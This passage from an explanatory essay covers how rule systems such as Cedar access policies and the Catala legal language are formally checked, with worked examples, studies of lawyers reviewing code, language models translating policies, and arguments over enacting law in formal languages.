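The order of the policies therefore makes no difference. If the savings rule were a "forbid" policy, it would refuse Ada wherever it appeared in the list, and no broad "allow" rule could cancel a firewall's block on payroll. Cedar policies also can't contain general loops or change data, so every decision finishes.

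Cutler and colleagues use a sample to-do list application to show how a developer can check a change. In the old version, one policy lets everyone create lists and view their own lists, and another forbids interns to create them. A developer replaces both with a single policy that lets everyone except interns do either. The other policies stay the same and don't affect these requests, so there are four cases:

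| Request | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else creates a list | Allowed | Allowed |
| Someone else views their own lists | Allowed | Allowed |
| An intern creates a list | Refused | Refused |
| An intern views their own lists | Allowed | Refused |

The new version allows no request that the old one refused. But in the last row, interns have lost access to their own lists, so the two versions aren't equivalent.

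A real application has too many users, teams and conditions for a table like this, so Cedar's compiler translates both versions into a formula for an SMT solver, which is a satisfiability solver that can also handle numbers, text and sets. When the developer wants to check that the new version grants nothing extra, the formula describes a request that the new version allows and the old one refuses. If the formula has no solution, no such request exists. When the developer wants to check that the versions are equivalent, the formula describes a request that either version allows and the other refuses. In this example, the solver finds an intern called Aaron who can no longer view his own lists, and the developer can fix the policy by excluding interns only from creating lists.

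Teams can contain other teams, which made the translation harder. Two teams can't contain each other, but the solver may report an example in which they do unless the formula rules it out. Ruling it out with a statement about all teams would make the problem undecidable, so Cutler and colleagues apply the restriction only to the users, teams and other items that the policies refer to. There are finitely many of these, so the problem stays decidable. Cutler and colleagues proved on paper that the solver then reports every real difference and no false ones. In 2024 they were still working on a machine-checked version of this proof.

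The equivalence check was timed on three sample applications, in which every policy that covered several actions was split into one policy per action. Another test used a faulty case, in which one action was a group and the split policies missed an action inside it. Translating and solving took between about 45 and 135 milliseconds. But the samples were small. In one form, two of them had only five and eight policies and policy templates, so these times don't show how long the check would take for thousands of policies.

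Rego, a rival to Cedar based on Datalog, is more expressive and lets people define their own ways of combining policies. Cutler and colleagues expect that an analysis tool for Rego would be difficult to build because Datalog equivalence is undecidable. But that theorem is about recursive rules, which Rego rejects, so it doesn't apply to Rego directly. Rego instead uses a built-in function to follow chains of any length. In Cutler and colleagues' tests, Cedar decided requests 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, although most of the researchers worked at Amazon and they chose the examples.

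Even a carefully designed language needs to be checked. Cutler and colleagues found several bugs while proving properties of Cedar's design in Lean. They then found nearly two dozen more by running the actual program and the mathematical model on the same random inputs. The proofs are about the model, so these tests are the evidence that the running program matches it.

Cedar's handling of errors can also surprise policy writers. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine ignores any policy that causes an error while it runs. Suppose a hospital forbids access to people whose contracts have ended, but one former employee's record has no end date. The "forbid" policy fails on her request, so the engine ignores it and any matching "permit" policy lets her in. An optional validator can warn about missing data like this beforehand.

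### Catala: a general rule and its exceptions

Tax and benefit laws usually state a general rule first and its exceptions later. Section 121 of the American tax code exempts up to $250,000 of the profit from selling a main home. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples, and another cancels the exemption for people who used it in the previous two years.

*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language with the same structure. The programmer puts the code for each paragraph next to that paragraph, so a lawyer can compare the two. In Catala, the heating supplement's award rule would be the general rule, and the savings limit would be an exception to it. The program would refuse Ada regardless of the order of the rules, and nobody would have to repeat the savings limit in the award rule. If two exceptions apply and neither has priority,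 the program reports an error instead of picking one.

The developers tested Catala on French family benefits, which depend on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. Their program has about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. On their test cases, it gave the same results as the government's online simulator. The simulator didn't cover children in the care of social services, so the developers also read its source code, which is part of a public project called OpenFisca, and found a mistake. The law exempts families with one child in France's overseas territories from an income cap, but the code applied the cap to them. OpenFisca's maintainers corrected the mistake after the developers reported it.

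The Catala developers found a real mistake in a simulator that tells families what benefits to expect. They didn't examine the much larger software that pays French social benefits, which has about 6.9 million lines of COBOL. They found the mistake by reading, without a solver or a proof, because writing out every exception had made them familiar enough with the law to notice that the simulator had left one out. Comparing results on ordinary families would probably never have revealed the omission.

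Later tools for Catala automate more of the checking. If a benefit starts on 31 January and lasts one month, the law may not specify whether it ends on 28 February or 1 March. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes a way to check whether a program's result depends on this choice. The check can find this kind of gap in the law without anyone having to think of the problematic date first.

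*CUTECat* (2024) is about crashes that can still happen in Catala programs, such as when a program divides by zero. Its method, concolic execution, runs the program on a real case and records each condition it checks. A solver then looks for a case that would change the result of one of those conditions, and the process repeats with the new case. If a rule divides an amount by the number of children, this method can find the case of a family with no children.

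### Whether lawyers can check the code

Merigoux and colleagues want lawyers to work with programmers and review Catala code, but don't expect them to write it. To find out whether lawyers could read the code, they gave 18 law students with no programming experience a short introduction and the code for the start of Section 121. They had deliberately reversed one comparison, replacing "at most" with "at least".

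After a 15-minute question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says. Two of them had spotted the reversed comparison. Merigoux and colleagues call this result very encouraging after a two-hour course, and the students were French and new to American tax law. But the other five were ready to certify code with a serious mistake in it. In a rule that requires two years' residence, for example, reversing the comparison would exempt people who had lived in the house too briefly and tax those who had lived there longer.

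The joint work is also slow. Four two-hour sessions covered about 15% of Section 121, though that portion contains the hardest exceptions. Merigoux and colleagues estimate that a small team could formalise the whole American tax code in a few years.

The French state has shown interest in Catala but doesn't appear to have adopted it for routine use. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* reports that the tax authority, DGFiP, was moving to a new compiler called Mlang, which modernises how DGFiP runs its existing tax code without rewriting that code in Catala. DGFiP also has a Catala project for income tax, whose task labels include "interpretation required" and "not validated". These labels suggest that lawyers and programmers are working on it in detail, but they aren't evidence that Catala calculates anyone's tax bill. Inria's *package catala*, the documentation for one release, describes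 the language as a research project with an unstable compiler.

### A termination test that gives false alarms

Engineers can keep a powerful rule language, instead of restricting it, and use a test that sometimes raises a false alarm. In the 1990s, the computer scientists Alexander Aiken, Joseph Hellerstein and Jennifer Widom developed such a test for database rules that run automatically when data changes. A change made by one rule can trigger another, so a chain of rules might never stop.

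The test draws a *triggering graph*, with a point for each rule and an arrow from one rule to another if the first can make a change that triggers the second. If no path of arrows leads back to where it started, the rules always stop. Take these three:

1. **Award rule:** when an income record changes, recalculate the supplement.
2. **Letter rule:** when the program recalculates a supplement, add a letter to the outbox.
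3. **Log rule:** when the program adds a letter to the outbox, add an entry to the log.

The arrows run from the award rule to the letter rule and from there to the log rule. Nothing reacts to a log entry, so one change to an income record leads to at most one recalculation, one letter and one log entry.

Now suppose a maintainer replaces the log rule with a confirmation rule: when the program adds a letter and the claimant's income record is marked "provisional", the program changes the mark to "confirmed". This changes an income record, so an arrow runs back to the award rule. The arrows form a loop, and the test warns that the rules may run forever.

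In fact the rules do stop. On the first round, the confirmation rule changes "provisional" to "confirmed", which triggers a second recalculation and a second letter. The confirmation rule then does nothing because the record is no longer provisional, so the claimant gets two letters in total. The test gives a false alarm because it checks only what kinds of data each rule can change, not whether the rules' conditions will still hold on the next round.

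Some false alarms are unavoidable because no program can decide for every set of such rules whether it stops. A test that never misses an endless loop must therefore sometimes warn about rules that do stop. Aiken, Hellerstein and Widom let a person examine each loop and declare that it ends, for example because every round deletes a record and no rule adds any. The maintainer here could do the same, since no rule changes a record back to "provisional". If somebody later adds a rule that does, the loop may no longer end, and someone has to examine it again.

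The warning is sometimes right. The rules for the council's hardship grant and the heating office's supplement would also form a loop, and they would pay and withdraw money forever. A program can quickly build the graph, even for a very large rule base, because it only has to compare pairs of rules, but it is harder to judge which loops would really run forever.

Aiken, Hellerstein and Widom also studied whether the order in which rules run can change the final result. Their test checks whether pairs of rules have the same effect in either order, and it too can give false alarms. It would correctly warn about the heating supplement, where the award rule and the savings rule give Ada opposite decisions.

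### What a proof leaves out

A proof can establish that a program matches its specification, the exact statement of what it should do, but not that the specification matches the law. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computer code, quotes Catala's developers as calling Catala programs "faithful-by-construction". Putting each paragraph of the law beside its code helps people compare them, but somebody still has to read the paragraph correctly. Guintchev and colleagues argue that mathematics can't close this gap, because people always have to translate what they intend into what they write.

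As an example, they wrote Article 6.1 of the driving-time regulation in Gallina, the language of a tool for checking proofs. Their version takes a list of daily driving times and requires that, if the list is a proper driving week, no time exceeds ten hours and at most two exceed nine.

This specification is incomplete because it depends on a separate, undefined function that determines whether the list is a proper driving week. Anyone defining that function would have to decide which week the Sunday-night shift belongs to, so the gap in the regulation remains. The specification also accepts any list that isn't a proper week, because in formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. A program could therefore match the specification and still accept a corrupted record as legal. Guintchev and colleagues meant the example as an illustration, and real software could reject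 corrupted records first, but someone would have to think to add that check.

The inputs may be wrong too. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) wrote the British Highway Code's rules on junctions in a restricted form of English that a computer can run, and tested them on simulated vehicles. They assumed that every sensor reading was correct. If a branch hides a stop sign from the sensors, a self-driving car could apply the rules correctly and still drive through the junction without stopping.

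Some instructions also needed extra rules. At a stop sign, a driver has to wait for "a safe gap in the traffic". A person judges this from experience, but a program needs a definition, perhaps in seconds and metres. A proof could show that the car always waits for the defined gap, but not that the gap is safe on a wet road.

Proofs also don't settle who may override a decision. Suppose a hospital's Cedar policies forbid doctors from opening the records of patients on other wards. Adding a "permit" policy for emergencies wouldn't help, because "forbid" always overrides "permit". The hospital has to decide who may open the records in an emergency and write that exception into the "forbid" policy itself. A solver can confirm that nobody else can use the exception, but not that the hospital chose the right people.

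Sartor and colleagues' system leaves some room for judgement. Monitors record possible violations, and a separate step determines whether each one is punishable or falls under an exception. If a driver breaks a rule to let an ambulance pass, the program can record what happened without automatically imposing a fine.

### Language models as translators

Translating rules by hand takes so long that researchers have tried using language models. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization*, had models write cloud access policies to match given specifications. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced an equivalent policy about 94% of the time, compared with about 46% for other models. The models could usually write valid code, so a check for syntax errors would have missed many of the failures.

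At 94% accuracy, about 12 of every 200 policies would be wrong. The researchers could find these errors by comparing each policy with a known specification, but an agency formalising a statute for the first time has no correct formal version to compare with. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the agency would still need another way to find those that remain.

One option is to translate the same text several times and look for disagreements. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) used language models, with optional human guidance, to turn written policies into logic. To check whether a statement followed from those policies, they translated it more than once and compared the versions. They report over 99% soundness, meaning that the system very rarely accepted a statement that didn't follow. A system can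 achieve this partly by giving no answer when its translations disagree, so the figure doesn't show how many questions it can answer.

An agency could apply the same idea to whole rule bases by having two models translate a benefits law separately, then using a solver to find an applicant whom the two versions treat differently. A lawyer could then check a concrete case against the statute, such as a pensioner with a low income and £20,000 in savings. This is probably easier than searching code for a reversed comparison, which most of the students in the Catala study who were ready to certify the code had missed. However, the solver finds no difference if both models make the same mistake or fill a gap in the law the same way.

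Georgetown University's Beeck Center tested language models on American public benefits rules in *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025). The models did better with detailed instructions and simple policies, and the center concluded that people must review their output. Review matters most for benefits because a single mistake in the code can affect everyone in the same position, as happened to cancer patients in Colorado.

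### Arguments over enacting law in a formal language

A legislature could avoid the problems of translating law into a formal language by enacting the formal version as the law. Guintchev and colleagues consider this option for laws that software is supposed to enforce. They compare formal and natural language against five legal principles and recommend neither.

The main argument for formal laws is that programmers would no longer decide what an unclear law means. All tachograph programs would fill the Sunday-midnight gap with the same democratically chosen definition. It would also become possible to prove mathematically that a program follows the law, which nobody can do when the law is written in ordinary prose. A public body could then certify that a product complies, and a driver could rely on the certificate without understanding the proof.

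The main objection is that hardly anyone could read such a law. Legal certainty requires that people can foresee the consequences of their actions, and a truck driver can't plan her week from a page of Gallina. Police officers and most members of parliament couldn't read it either, so it is doubtful how democratic the choice would be. Guintchev and colleagues also distinguish between describing how a program works and giving reasons for a decision. A formal law helps describe the program, but a person who wants to challenge a fine also needs to know why the authorities think the rule applies to her.

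Ordinary language also leaves room for common sense. The driving-time regulation defines a week as ending at 24:00 on Sunday. In principle, a leap second can shorten a day. If timekeepers removed the last second of a Sunday, that day would have no 24:00, and a very literal program might calculate that the week lasted 14 days. No judge would accept this, and Guintchev and colleagues agree that it would defeat the law's purpose, but they object to leaving the correction to programmers.

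Others doubt that legislators should try to remove every gap in the law. Merigoux and colleagues cite Layman Allen, who proposed in 1956 that lawyers use symbolic logic to make statutes clearer. Allen thought that courts would always have to fill some gaps, and that it would be wrong to take this role from them entirely. For instance, a definition of a safe gap in traffic may work badly on a road the drafters never considered.

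A legislature could get much of the benefit without enacting any code. It could have lawyers and programmers formalise a bill before the vote, use their questions to improve the wording, and publish the formal version as guidance. The text would still be the law, so a court could correct a mistake in the code. Drafters who had to assign the Sunday-night shift to a week would probably have noticed the gap and added a sentence to close it. Formalising bills would take time before every vote, and again whenever the legislature amended the law. It would also improve the wording only if lawmakers were willing to settle the questions it raised, and they sometimes leave wording vague because they can't agree.
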